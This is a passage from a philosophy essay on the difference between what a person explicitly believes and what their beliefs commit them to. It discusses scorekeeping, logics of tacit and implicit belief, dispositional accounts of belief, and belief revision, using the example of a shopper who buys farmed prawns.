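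The first report uses terms that Ana would accept. The second describes the crackers in Marco's terms, and Ana might protest that she never said that. On Brandom's account, both reports can describe the same commitment, and the contrast between them lets speakers make explicit how their understandings differ. He denies that *de re* reports pick out a special type of belief with a particularly intimate connection to its object, though Loeffler (2014) notes that most philosophers now accept some version of that view.

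Marco faces the same choice when he works out the consequences of Ana's views. If he uses only premises that she accepts, her views about prawns imply nothing about the crackers, because she doesn't know what is in them. If he adds the ingredients listed on the label, her views imply that it is wrong to buy the crackers, which is the opposite of what she has just said. On Marco's score, she is now committed to a claim she would reject, though she hasn't reasoned badly and may well agree with him once he shows her the packet.

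Marco should use Ana's premises to judge how well she reasons or to predict what she will put in her basket. If he is shopping for her, he should pay attention to the label, just as someone who wants to help Fred should notice which box the diamond is in. But a *de re* score depends on the scorekeeper's own beliefs, so if Marco has misread the label, he will attribute a commitment to Ana based on his mistake. The risk is greater when the added premise is controversial. Suppose Marco believes that buying milk pays for the suffering of cows, and Ana disagrees. He could combine her principle with his premise and say that she is committed to giving up milk. She could reasonably reply that this is his conclusion and that he should argue for the premise before putting it on her score.

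### Whose logic?

People can also disagree about which rules of inference to use. J. Robert G. Williams, in *Commitment issues in the naive theory of belief*, imagines an argument between Ada, who accepts classical logic, and Beth, who accepts intuitionistic logic. Beth doubts the following claim:

> (R) There are irrational numbers $x$ and $y$ such that $x^y$ is rational.

An irrational number is one that can't be written as a fraction of whole numbers. Write $c$ for $\sqrt{2}^{\sqrt{2}}$. Ada gets Beth to accept four premises:

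1. $\sqrt{2}$ is irrational.
2. If $c$ is rational, then R is true, because we can take $x = y = \sqrt{2}$.
3. Raising $c$ to the power $\sqrt{2}$ gives a rational number:

$$c^{\sqrt{2}} = \left(\sqrt{2}^{\sqrt{2}}\right)^{\sqrt{2}} = \sqrt{2}^{\,\sqrt{2}\times\sqrt{2}} = \sqrt{2}^{\,2} = 2.$$

4. If $c$ is not rational, then R is true, because we can take $x = c$ and $y = \sqrt{2}$, and by premise 3 the result is 2.

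Ada now reasons that $c$ is either rational or not rational. If it is rational, R is true by premise 2, and if it isn't, R is true by premise 4. So R is true either way, and Ada tells Beth that she is committed to R.

Beth replies that she never accepted that $c$ must be either rational or not rational. Classical logic includes the law of excluded middle, on which every claim of the form "$A$ or not $A$" is true. Intuitionists don't accept this as a general law. They hold that to prove "$A$ or $B$" we must be able to prove one of the two, and to prove that something exists we must be able to produce an example. Ada gives two candidate pairs but doesn't prove which one works.

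Beth's own rules still commit her to not denying R, though her four premises don't commit her to asserting it. Suppose R were false. Then $c$ could not be rational, since by premise 2 that would make R true. But if $c$ is not rational, premise 4 makes R true, which contradicts the supposition. So R cannot be false. A classical logician would conclude that R is true, but an intuitionist does not accept the step from "not not R" to "R".

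Williams distinguishes two conceptions of commitment that Ada and Beth might adopt. On the *externalist* conception, a person is committed to whatever follows from their beliefs by the correct logic, whether or not they accept that logic. On the *internalist* conception, they are committed to whatever follows by the logic they accept. If both women are externalists, they will still disagree about whether Beth is committed to R, because they disagree about which logic is correct. If both are internalists, Ada can agree that the premises don't commit Beth to R and still think that R follows from them.

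The externalist conception suits a listener who wants to know what the world must be like if Beth's beliefs are true. If classical logic is correct, her four premises can't all be true while R is false, so a mathematician who trusts the premises can rely on R whatever Beth thinks of it. But in practice, every scorekeeper has to use the logic they believe to be correct. Ada's externalist score for Beth therefore has the same weakness as Marco's *de re* score for Ana, since Ada will count her own mistakes as Beth's commitments.

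The internalist conception is better for judging whether Beth is reasonable. She has understood the argument, found the step she rejects and explained why she rejects it, so it would be odd to accuse her of failing to think things through. Williams holds that internalist commitment is the kind that matters for rationality. He also considers people who accept no particular logic because they have considered the options carefully and remain unsure. Such a person may be committed to R on the supposition that classical logic is correct, without being committed to R outright. In *Rational Illogicality*, Williams (2018) treats such considered uncertainty as a problem for theories that give logic a special role in rationality, and develops a probability-based account of rational belief that gives logic no such role.

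Internalism has an awkward consequence when people accept bad rules of inference. Suppose Rex thinks that "if $A$ then $B$" and "$B$" together entail "$A$". He believes that if it rained the street is wet, and that the street is wet. On the internalist conception, he is committed to the view that it rained, even though the street may be wet because someone washed a car. Knowing this commitment helps us predict how Rex will think and judge whether he follows his own standards, but it gives nobody else a reason to believe that it rained.

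Nor does internalism limit people to the consequences they can see. There is another proof of R, which uses $\sqrt{2}$ and $\log_2 9$, the power to which we must raise 2 to get 9:

$$\sqrt{2}^{\,\log_2 9} = 2^{\frac{1}{2}\log_2 9} = 2^{\log_2 3} = 3.$$

If $\log_2 9$ were a fraction $m/n$ of positive whole numbers, then $2^m$ would equal $9^n$, which is impossible because the first is even and the second is odd. So $\log_2 9$ is irrational. This proof produces a specific pair of numbers, and an intuitionist can accept every step. If Beth already accepted the ordinary facts about powers and logarithms, she was committed to R by her own rules before Ada said anything, even though Ada's argument didn't show it.

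Most everyday cases don't require a choice between the two logics. Ana's three beliefs imply, by rules that Ada and Beth both accept, that it is wrong to buy farmed prawns, so she has that commitment on either conception.

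## Tacit and dispositional belief

A scorekeeper who wants to work out Ana's commitments has to begin with what she already believes, and nobody could list all of it. Ana herself has consciously thought about only a small part. Philosophers have proposed several tests for whether a person believes something they have never considered, and it helps to try each of them on the same four claims:

1. *Zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats.* Daniel Dennett used this example in 1978, guessing that the thought had never occurred to anyone in his audience.
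2. *48,317 + 26,594 = 74,911.* Ana can add, but she has never done this sum.
3. *It is wrong to buy farmed prawns.* Ana could get here in two steps. Her second and third beliefs imply that buying farmed prawns pays for the suffering of a creature that can feel, and her first belief implies that paying for this is wrong.
4. *The Riemann hypothesis*, as it stood for a mathematician in 1900 who accepted the usual axioms.

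### What a person has stored

By the strictest test, a person believes only what she has stored in memory. All four claims fail this test. That may be right for the last three, but it is odd to deny that Ana believes the first, since she would be astonished to see a zebra in an overcoat.

Eric Schwitzgebel, a critic of representationalism, shows in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025) how much this test would leave out. His character Cynthia knows that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager, a cheap beer, in the door of her fridge. She would also agree at once that there are at least three cheap beers in the kitchen and that there are fewer than 100 bottles in the fridge. Schwitzgebel imagines that such claims vary in nine features, including number, place and price, each with ten possible values. That gives a billion beliefs about the beer. If Cynthia stored even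 1% of them, she would need ten million representations for one small set of facts.

It is also hard to tell which ones she stores. She might store the claim about Lucky Lager and infer that there is beer, or she might store both. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, treat such questions as empirical. Inferring something normally takes longer than retrieving it, so a person who has stored only "there are eight planets" should judge that claim faster than "there are fewer than 127 planets". They admit that speed alone doesn't settle the matter, because remembering an old password may take longer than judging whether there are more atoms in the universe than presidents named Bush, which few people have ever considered. Schwitzgebel doubts that researchers could separate such differences in speed from the time people need to process the words. We might still learn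 something about Cynthia from a well-matched pair of sentences, but nobody could sort a billion beliefs this way.

How much a person stores also depends on the format in which memory holds information. In a list of sentences, each fact needs its own entry. But some philosophers think memory works partly like a map. A single map of Ana's town would represent that the station is south of the market, that the market is north of the station, and how far each is from the river. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that moving one landmark on a map changes many such facts at once. If Ana has maps in her head, she has stored a lot that would otherwise look tacit, although it is hard to see how a map would represent the absence of overcoats.

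### What follows quickly

A more generous test also counts whatever the person could quickly derive from what they have stored. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this idea to Dennett. Hartry Field, an early representationalist, recognized that this test has no sharp cutoff. The claim about zebras passes and the Riemann hypothesis fails, but the sum could go either way, depending on how long we give Ana and whether she has a pencil.

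But the test also counts as beliefs some claims that people don't seem to believe. In *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, Schwitzgebel gives the example that 112 is not divisible by 3. A number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is, and 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, so anyone who knows the rule can get the answer in a couple of seconds. Yet it seems wrong to say they believed it before adding the digits.

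If people tacitly believe whatever follows from their stored beliefs, contradictions make the problem much worse. Suppose Ana has read on a sign that her shop closes at eight and on a leaflet that it doesn't, and has stored both claims. From "the shop closes at eight" it follows that either the shop closes at eight or the moon is made of cheese. Together with "the shop does not close at eight", this implies that the moon is made of cheese. The same two steps work for any claim, so by this test Ana would tacitly believe everything. The obvious repair is to count only the inferences she is inclined to make, which would exclude the one about the moon.

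### What comes easily

In *Change in view* (2008), a chapter drawn from his 1986 book, Harman treats explicit belief as all-or-nothing for the purposes of a theory of reasoning, but implicit belief as a matter of degree. The degree depends on how easily and automatically a person can infer the claim from their explicit beliefs. A gifted mental calculator might therefore believe the sum implicitly when Ana does not, even if they have the same explicit beliefs.

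Ana could easily draw the conclusion about prawns, but her Friday orders suggest that she doesn't draw it automatically. If implicit belief requires drawing the conclusion both easily and automatically, she has at most a weak implicit belief.

People also make automatic inferences that are wrong. In one well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many of those who get the ball's price wrong answer "ten cents" straight away. If being easy and automatic to infer is enough to make something a tacit belief, they tacitly believed that the ball cost ten cents as soon as they accepted the two facts about the prices, even though those facts entail that it cost five. On this test, a person's tacit beliefs can therefore contradict what the person is committed to.

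### Saying yes when asked

In *Tacit Belief* (1986), William Lycan looked for counterexamples to a series of possible definitions. A natural definition to start with is that people tacitly believe whatever they would agree to if asked. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains tacit belief partly in this way, using the example that Ronald McDonald was never president of the United States.

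But asking a question can create the belief. An opinionated man may form a view about the best route to Porto as soon as he hears the question, and in experiments on "choice blindness" people give reasons for choices they never made. A question can also prompt people to look for evidence. If we ask Ana whether the kitchen smells of gas, she will sniff before she answers. We could count only answers that come from what the person had already stored. That would exclude Ana's answer about the gas, but it would still include her answer to the sum if we let her work it out. If we give her a time limit, we again have to argue about how quickly she must answer.

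Mark Crimmins took another approach in *Tacitness and Virtual Beliefs* (1992). On his account, people have a *virtual* belief in a claim if they already think and act much as they would if they believed it explicitly. This gives plausible answers. Ana virtually believes the claim about zebras and overcoats, because storing it as an explicit belief would change almost nothing about her. She doesn't virtually believe the sum, because if she had stored it, she could give the answer without working it out. Nor does she virtually believe that it is wrong to buy farmed prawns, because if she had stored that belief, she would probably hesitate at the freezer or feel bad on Fridays, and she does neither.

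The drawback is that "as if" also comes in degrees, and a representationalist may have to give up too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a chess program that almost always tries to bring its queen out early. Nothing in the program represents the rule "get the queen out early", or anything from which the rule quickly follows. The pattern results from its other strategies. If a similar pattern in a person were enough for belief, what the person had represented would no longer matter, and representationalism would risk becoming dispositionalism.

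### Beliefs not yet formed

Robert Audi thought that philosophers credit people with far too many beliefs. In *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (1994), he argued that people can retrieve a dispositional belief from memory, whereas those with only a disposition to believe must still form the belief. A dispositional belief is like the fragility of a fired cup, while a disposition to believe is like wet clay's capacity to become fragile when fired.

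A belief someone already holds is easy to confuse with one she would form only when asked, because both produce the same answer. If someone asks Ana whether zebras wear overcoats, she will say "no" at once in either case, so her answer can't show whether she already believed it. We learn more from what she did before anyone asked. Suppose a man telling a story in a restaurant is shouting. If a friend asks whether he is being loud, he will realize that he is, but if he had already believed it, he would probably have lowered his voice. Ana's Friday orders are the same kind of evidence.

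We can learn less from Ana's conduct about whether she believes that zebras don't wear overcoats, because she has never had a reason to act on that thought. If she saw a zebra in an overcoat, her astonishment could come from her general expectations about animals, without any separate belief about overcoats. Whether to say she believed all along that zebras don't wear them seems to me mostly a choice about how to use the word "believe."

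For an ordinary person, the tests seem to give these verdicts:

| | Stored | Quickly derivable | Easy and automatic | As if stored | Audi's distinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebras and overcoats | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disposition to believe |
| The sum | No | Unclear | No | No | At most a disposition to believe |
| Buying farmed prawns | No | Yes | Easy, not automatic | No | Disposition to believe |
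| The Riemann hypothesis | No | No | No | No | Neither |

A logician can give explicit belief a symbol of its own and leave these disputes to others. A scorekeeper can often ignore them too. Let $A$ be the set of Ana's explicit beliefs and $T$ the set of her tacit ones. If everything in $T$ follows logically from $A$, then

$$\mathrm{Cn}(A \cup T) = \mathrm{Cn}(A),$$

so adding her tacit beliefs leaves her entailed commitments unchanged. She is committed to the conclusion about prawns whether or not she tacitly believes it. The zebras are different. What Ana has stored about animals and clothes makes it overwhelmingly likely that no wild zebra wears an overcoat, but it probably doesn't entail it. If she believes it anyway, she has an extra premise, and anything that follows from it goes on her score.

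The boundary also affects how we should judge Ana. If she already believes that buying farmed prawns is wrong, she acts against her own view every Friday. If she is only disposed to believe it, she has overlooked something.

### When words and conduct disagree

Unlike Ana, who hasn't formed a view about buying prawns, some people sincerely state a view but act as if they believed the opposite. Drayson, in *The fragmented mind*, lists this mismatch as a reason for attributing unspoken mental states to people, separate from the idea that they believe whatever follows from their beliefs. In cases of mismatch, the attribution is meant to explain behaviour.

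We normally assume that people say what they believe and that their beliefs guide what they do. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that these assumptions can't both hold in every case, and gives the example of an elite athlete who incorrectly describes how to play their sport. So either some beliefs don't show up in what people say, or some of the states that guide action aren't beliefs.

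Schwitzgebel's standard example is Juliet, a white philosophy professor. She has studied the evidence on race and intelligence, is convinced that all races are equally intelligent, and argues for this sincerely. Yet black students never look bright to her on the first day of class, and she is more surprised when one of them makes an insightful comment than when a white student does. The bias affects her grading. In Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, four rival accounts of such cases appear:

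- Juliet believes what she sincerely judges, and something other than belief drives her reactions. Tamar Gendler calls it *alief*.
- She believes what her reactions suggest, and is alienated from that belief.
- Her belief shifts with the situation.
- She believes both that the races are equally intelligent and that they are not.

Schwitzgebel argues against the first account that reason and habit are not so clearly separate. His habits adjust to the facts when he starts using a new car park, while many considered opinions resist evidence. The second account leaves out what Juliet would defend in an argument. The third leaves open what she believes while she is mowing the lawn and thinking about neither race nor students. He thinks the fourth causes confusion unless we also say in which respects she acts like an egalitarian and in which she doesn't, and he sees nothing to add once we have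 said that.

### Dispositional profiles

His own answer is that Juliet is *in between* believing and not believing. It rests on an account of belief that Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, sets out in detail. Each belief has a *dispositional stereotype*, the cluster of dispositions that we are apt to associate with it. For the belief that there is beer in the fridge, these fall into three groups:

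- *behavioural*, such as going to the fridge when one wants a beer;
- *phenomenal*, or concerned with conscious experience, such as feeling surprised if the beer has gone;
- *cognitive*, such as concluding that there is beer in the house.

A person has the belief if they match the stereotype closely enough in the respects that matter in the context. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. A person can also have an excuse for not showing one of the dispositions. If Joe denies having any beer because he is stingy with it, his denial doesn't count against his believing that it is there.

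Juliet has no such excuse, and her dispositions only partly fit the belief she professes. If we want to know which side she will take in a debate, we can say that she believes in equality, but a black student deciding whether to take her class could fairly say that she doesn't. Schwitzgebel holds that once we have described all her dispositions, there is no further fact about what she really believes.

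This differs from having middling confidence. His character Geraldine sometimes denies with complete sincerity that her teenage son smokes marijuana, and at other times sees through the boy's denials. She doesn't feel 50% sure at either time.

### What the profile leaves out

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think there is a further fact about what the person has stored and when they can retrieve it. They hold that people store beliefs in separate *fragments*, which can contradict one another. Juliet could have an egalitarian belief in one fragment that she uses when she plans and speaks, and a racist belief in another that affects her quick reactions.

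Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that "in-between" covers several different conditions. A man who can pick out an old friend's name from a list, but can't recall it unaided, has trouble retrieving a belief he still has. Antonio, who feels sure of a higher power in church and argues as an agnostic in seminars, has contradictory beliefs. Moore and Botterill put Juliet in a third group, where a conscious belief conflicts with information that only unconscious processes use. They compare this with blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex can steer around objects they say they can't see. If they are right, a hint would presumably be enough for the forgotten name, but more argument about equality would do little for Juliet, who has already heard it and agrees.

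A second objection, which Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue for, is that a disposition can't produce behaviour without some mental event, just as a fragile glass doesn't break unless something hits it. They think the best candidate for this event is the activation of a representation. Their evidence includes an old card-sorting experiment, in which people asked to pick out the spades and clubs were faster and made fewer mistakes than people asked to pick out the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts. The two instructions select the same cards, so the difference must come from how people represent the task. A dispositionalist can say that the two groups have different dispositions, but has no obvious way to explain why. The experiment also shows how far belief can differ from commitment, since both instructions commit a person to the same pile, given what everyone knows about a pack of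 cards.

Moore and Botterill's main objection is that most beliefs have no stereotype, because what a belief leads someone to do depends on everything else in their mind. Socrates believed that his cup contained enough hemlock to kill him, and drank it. Someone who believes it is 6.30 a.m. may jump out of bed or go back to sleep, and the belief that Napoleon died on St Helena hardly affects most people's conduct. They say that beer in the fridge is a convenient example only because so many people want beer.

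Schwitzgebel can treat Socrates as an excused exception, but he would need a great many excuses, all referring to the person's other beliefs and desires. That is a serious problem for the claim that a belief is nothing more than a profile, but less of one for the verdict on Juliet. Moore and Botterill themselves accept that what a person really believes can be indeterminate, even when we know what the person has represented. Some views also combine the two approaches. Kaye (1990) identified having a belief with being disposed to use an appropriate representation in reasoning and decisions, which leaves room for someone like Juliet, who uses it in some decisions and not in others.

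All these explanations may give belief too large a role. Crane and Farkas (2022), in *The Limits of the Doxastic*, point out that people can be terrified on a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon while fully convinced that it is safe. Someone who favours white students may simply prefer their company, which is objectionable but doesn't require a belief about intelligence. Crane and Farkas also question whether the unconscious mind divides into separate beliefs and desires.

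Their point fits Ana very well, since she may order prawns only because she likes them, but it fits Juliet less well. When a black student makes a clever remark, she is surprised, seemingly because she expected otherwise, and taste alone can hardly explain that expectation.

### Commitment and disposition in the same person

Akeel Bilgrami, a colleague of Levi's at Columbia, offers a description of Juliet that doesn't leave her in between. In *Self-Knowledge and Resentment* (2006), he argues that words like "belief" and "desire" can refer either to a disposition or to a commitment. Someone with a commitment is prepared to accept criticism for failing to live up to it and to try to do better. *Psychoanalysis as Technology* (Bilgrami 2006) credits Levi with persuading him to think of such states as commitments.

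On this view, Juliet is fully committed to the equality of the races but has dispositions that conflict with it. She doesn't have two contradictory commitments, because she doesn't endorse her reactions or think anything should follow from them. If a colleague showed her that she had marked a black student's essay too harshly, she would accept the criticism and change the mark. Schwitzgebel's description allows for this, since his Juliet may know about her bias and sometimes deliberately tries to read black students' comments generously.

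The question "What does Juliet really believe?" combines a question about her dispositions with one about her commitments. We need to know her dispositions to predict how she will mark a pile of essays, and her commitments to work out what she would have to change to live up to her own view. Saying the right words is not enough to acquire a commitment in Bilgrami's sense. If a professor avowed equality but brushed off every complaint about grading and never tried to improve, we would have little reason to attribute that commitment.

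Ana's case is different again because her commitment comes from her other beliefs. As far as anyone can tell, she has no settled disposition to deny that buying prawns is wrong, and she hasn't taken a stand on the question. Bilgrami's test is still useful for checking whether she accepts the commitment, by seeing whether she treats her next order of prawns as a lapse once a friend has pointed it out.

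### Which side observers call real

People's own values may influence their judgments of what someone is like "deep down". George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe tested this in *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014). In their first study, participants were more likely to see a person's true self in behaviour they considered morally good than in behaviour they considered bad. The second study compared liberals' and conservatives' responses to changes in behaviour that the two groups would evaluate differently. Each group tended to think that the person's true self had emerged when they approved of the change.

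A third study tested whether people simply think of feelings, or of considered beliefs, as the truer part of a person. One version described Mark, an evangelical Christian who believes that homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to men. In another, Mark believed that homosexuality was acceptable but had negative feelings about it. In both versions, observers' moral views affected whether they assigned his belief or his feeling to his true self.

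Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2018) later found the tendency to see the true self as good in Russia, Singapore and Colombia as well as the United States, and even among people with a low opinion of humanity. The result is therefore less likely to reflect only American ideas about the self. But these studies used short descriptions of invented people and concerned a "true self", which is a broader notion than belief. They also measured what observers think, so they can't show whether Mark's attraction or his principle is more truly his, or whether there is any fact about that.

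They do give a reason to distrust confident answers about people like Juliet and Ana. A vegetarian friend may say that Ana's concern for animals is the real Ana and the Friday order a bad habit, while a prawn farmer with the same evidence may say that the order shows what she really thinks and the principle is just talk. An assistant that relied on either to interpret her would partly be acting on that person's values.

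## Logics that separate held from entailed beliefs

A logician describing Ana has to represent both what she believes and what her beliefs entail. In 1962 Jaakko Hintikka published a logic that used one symbol for belief. Under its rules, Ana already believes that buying farmed prawns is wrong, because her beliefs entail it. Later logicians looked for systems in which she could believe her premises without believing the conclusion.

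To compare these systems, let $f$ stand for "prawns can feel", $s$ for "buying farmed prawns pays for their suffering" and $w$ for "it is wrong to buy farmed prawns". Ana's general principle implies a claim about prawns in particular, and for simplicity we can suppose that she believes that claim outright. Her three beliefs are then

$$(f \wedge s) \rightarrow w, \qquad f, \qquad s,$$

and together they entail $w$.

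### Worlds compatible with Ana's beliefs

In this kind of logic, a possible world is a complete and consistent way things might be. If Ana doesn't know whether it is raining, some of the worlds compatible with her beliefs are wet and some are dry. When she sees rain through the window, she rules out the dry ones. On Hintikka's approach, Ana believes a claim $\varphi$ (written $B\varphi$) if and only if $\varphi$ is true in every world compatible with what she believes.

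Closure follows in three steps:

1. Suppose Ana believes $\varphi_1, \dots, \varphi_n$, and these entail $\psi$.
2. Take any world compatible with her beliefs. All of $\varphi_1, \dots, \varphi_n$ are true there, and because the world is logically possible, $\psi$ is true there too.
3. This holds whichever of those worlds we take, so $\psi$ is true in all of them, and Ana believes $\psi$.

So she believes $w$. She also believes every logical truth, since a logical truth holds in every world. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, lists seven forms of the problem. Closure under entailment is the strongest, because the other six follow from it.

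### What she could not defensibly deny

Hintikka knew that people miss consequences, but he kept his rules and reinterpreted the operator. Suppose Ana knows her three premises but says she doesn't know whether it is wrong to buy farmed prawns. If someone could show her, by an argument she would accept, that it is wrong given what she says she knows, it would be irrational for her to keep saying she doesn't know. Hintikka, who was writing about knowledge, calls a position like hers *indefensible*. Applied to belief, his interpretation means that the closed operator covers what a person could not defensibly refuse to accept while keeping their premises. This is close to Levi's reading of a closed set as a list of commitments.

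Jago argues that the definition doesn't match the logic in either direction. Almost anyone would accept, with little or no argument, that nothing can be red all over and green all over at once, but Hintikka's rules don't deliver this because it is not a truth of logic. The rules also count as valid some arguments that would not persuade Beth, the intuitionist who rejected a step in Ada's proof, or anyone faced with a sentence too long to read.

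We could repair the definition by requiring only a logical proof, whether or not the person would accept it. But then "indefensible" just means that the conclusion follows from the premises, which can't explain why anyone ought to believe it. Jago's objection is a good one against using indefensibility to justify the rules, but it doesn't affect a logician who only wants a symbol for what follows from Ana's beliefs and who defends the "ought" separately.

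In 1975 Hintikka tried changing the worlds instead, allowing some that contain a contradiction too subtle for the person to notice. He compared evaluating a sentence to drawing objects from an urn, with one draw for each nested "every" or "some". In his impossible worlds the contents of the urn change between draws, but only after more draws than the person's own sentences require. On this account, mathematicians can accept some axioms without believing all the theorems, and can learn something from the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It doesn't help with Ana, whose conclusion needs no extra draws.

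### Levesque's two operators

In 1984 the computer scientist Hector Levesque gave explicit and implicit belief separate operators, $B$ and $L$. For explicit belief he replaced possible worlds with *situations*, in which a claim can be true, false, neither or both. A person explicitly believes whatever is true in all the situations they allow for. They implicitly believe whatever is true in all the possible worlds that fit at least one of those situations.

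Suppose she allows for two situations:

| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $f$: prawns can feel | True | True and false |
| $s$: buying them pays for their suffering | True | True |
| $w$: it is wrong to buy them | True | Neither |

Her second and third beliefs are true in both situations. The conditional is also true in both. It counts as true whenever its "if" part is false, and $f$ is both true and false in situation 2. But $w$ is not true in situation 2, so Ana doesn't explicitly believe it. She does implicitly believe it, because $w$ is true in every possible world that fits situation 1, and no possible world fits situation 2.

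Explicit belief still obeys several rules:

- Ana explicitly believes "$\varphi$ and $\psi$" exactly when she explicitly believes both $\varphi$ and $\psi$.
- If she explicitly believes $\varphi$, she explicitly believes "$\varphi$ or $\psi$", whatever $\psi$ is.
- She can remove double negations, and exchange "not both $\varphi$ and $\psi$" for "not $\varphi$ or not $\psi$".

A believer need not believe every logical truth, because a situation can leave a question open. She also does not always infer $\psi$ from $\varphi$ and "if $\varphi$ then $\psi$".

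The logic gives the right verdict on Ana for a strange reason. In any situation where all three of her premises are true, either $w$ is true or one of $f$ and $s$ is both true and false. So she explicitly believes

$$w \vee (f \wedge \neg f) \vee (s \wedge \neg s).$$

In words, either it is wrong to buy farmed prawns, or prawns both can and can't feel, or buying them both does and doesn't pay for their suffering. Nothing in Ana's story suggests that she takes the last two possibilities seriously. Her trouble is that she has never put her three beliefs together, whereas in Levesque's logic she automatically believes their conjunction.

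### Awareness

Levesque's original logic described a single person and could not express beliefs about beliefs. Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern removed both limits in a 1985 preliminary report, *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, and went on to develop other logics. The full 1988 version stresses that people fall short of omniscience for several reasons, so one remedy may not suit every case.

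Their best-known logic keeps Hintikka's closed operator for implicit belief and adds a set $\mathcal{A}$ of sentences that the person is aware of. Writing $X$ for explicit belief, we have

$$X\varphi \quad \text{if and only if} \quad L\varphi \ \text{ and } \ \varphi \in \mathcal{A}.$$

If Ana's awareness set contains her three premises but not $w$, she explicitly believes the premises and only implicitly believes the conclusion.

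Being "aware" of a claim might mean having the concepts needed to understand it, so someone who has never heard of prawns can't explicitly believe anything about them. On that reading, Ana is aware of $w$, because $w$ is part of a conditional she believes. She would therefore explicitly believe $w$, which is the result we wanted to avoid. To avoid it, we have to let $\mathcal{A}$ be any set of sentences, including one that contains a conditional but not its parts.

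The standing objection to awareness logic is that this freedom lets us choose the awareness set to fit any case. Take any consistent set $E$ of sentences that a person explicitly believes. Let the worlds compatible with their beliefs be all those in which everything in $E$ is true, and let $\mathcal{A} = E$. Then the person explicitly believes exactly the sentences in $E$. The logic can represent Ana as believing her premises without believing $w$, but it can equally well represent her as believing $w$ and never having noticed that prawns can feel, and it gives no reason to expect one pattern over the other.

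Parikh objects that such devices adjust the logic without first settling what it is meant to model. His example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, which was unproved when he wrote in 2007. If it is true, it is true in every possible world, so everyone implicitly believes it. Mathematicians were aware of it in the ordinary sense but didn't know whether it was true. We could leave it out of their awareness sets, but then "awareness" would be little more than a name for whatever separates implicit from explicit belief.

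One way to limit this freedom is to compute awareness from a *belief base*, a list of the person's explicit beliefs, as Song (2022) does, instead of treating it as a separate ingredient. If we compute it from the vocabulary of the base, Ana is aware of $w$ because she has all the concepts it uses. She still doesn't explicitly believe it, because it isn't on the list. This describes her better than either version above. It also begins with what she believes and works out what follows, whereas Fagin and Halpern begin with everything that follows and filter it. We still have to specify the base itself. Giordani, in *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief*, also looks for an alternative to defining explicit belief as implicit belief plus awareness.

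### Beliefs that never meet

Fagin and Halpern's logic of *local reasoning* comes closer to explaining her lapse. It gives a person several frames of mind, each with its own set of possible worlds. The person believes a claim if it is true in every world in at least one of these sets. They implicitly believe whatever is true in every world that all the sets share, as if they had pooled their frames of mind.

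Suppose Ana thinks about ethics in one frame of mind, animal biology in another and the fishing industry in a third:

- In the first, she allows for every world where $(f \wedge s) \rightarrow w$ is true.
- In the second, she allows for every world where $f$ is true.
- In the third, she allows for every world where $s$ is true.

Each set includes worlds where $w$ is false, so she doesn't believe $w$. But $w$ is true in every world common to all three sets, so she implicitly believes it. This fits the story that she has never considered her three beliefs together. Within each frame of mind, however, she still believes every consequence of the claim she has in view.

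The following table compares the four logics on the claim about prawns and two irrelevant claims. For Levesque's logic and for Fagin and Halpern's awareness logic, it shows explicit belief.

| If Ana believes her three premises, must she also believe... | $w$? | "Prawns can feel or Lisbon is in Peru"? | "Lisbon is in Peru or it isn't"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hintikka | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Levesque | No | Yes | No |
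| Awareness | Only if it is in $\mathcal{A}$ | Only if it is in $\mathcal{A}$ | Only if it is in $\mathcal{A}$ |
| Local reasoning | No | Yes | Yes |

### Noticing a question

In awareness logic, we can add a sentence to Ana's awareness set without changing her implicit beliefs. Levi likewise distinguishes becoming aware of a commitment from changing it. Hill (2012), in *Awareness and equilibrium*, doubts that the two can always be separated so clearly.

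One of his characters, Jim, is an air-traffic controller. Ten minutes ago he told ground control that a flight was at certain coordinates, and he hasn't thought about it since. When a colleague who doesn't know the plane's location mentions the flight, Jim no longer believes that it is at those coordinates. He seems to have changed his mind just because someone drew his attention to the question.

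Jim's case is easy to explain, because he believed that the plane was at those coordinates *at that time*, and he still does. Hill's example of Rich, a climate scientist, is harder because the date is fixed. In 2008 Rich predicts how big the hole in the ozone layer will be at the end of December 2009. In January 2010 someone asks him how big it is. He remembers his prediction but suspends judgment, because a research group has the measurements or soon will. He has learned nothing new about the hole. If we say that his belief had lapsed earlier, then it changed while he was neither learning anything relevant nor thinking about the question, and Hill points out that nearly all current models rule this out.

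Perhaps Rich is as confident in his prediction as ever but won't rely on it when something better is available. If so, his commitments haven't changed. But if Hill is right, we can't always find out what people were committed to by drawing their attention to a question and recording the answer, because the attention may change their commitments.

### Milk in the fridge

The logics above mostly describe a person at one moment. The dominant theory of how beliefs change is the AGM model, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents a person by a closed *belief set* $K$. To *contract* $K$ by a claim is to remove the claim, along with enough other beliefs that what remains no longer entails it. To *revise* $K$ by a claim is to add it while keeping the set consistent, which we can do by first removing its negation:

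$$K * \varphi = (K \div \neg\varphi) + \varphi.$$

An example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson shows what can go wrong when a belief set $K$ is closed under logical consequence. Suppose Ana believes that Paris is the capital of France ($p$) and that there is milk in her fridge ($m$). Together, these beliefs entail that Paris is the capital of France if and only if there is milk in her fridge ($p \leftrightarrow m$), because a biconditional is true whenever both sides are true. Since $K$ is closed, it also contains this biconditional. Ana then opens the fridge and finds no milk.

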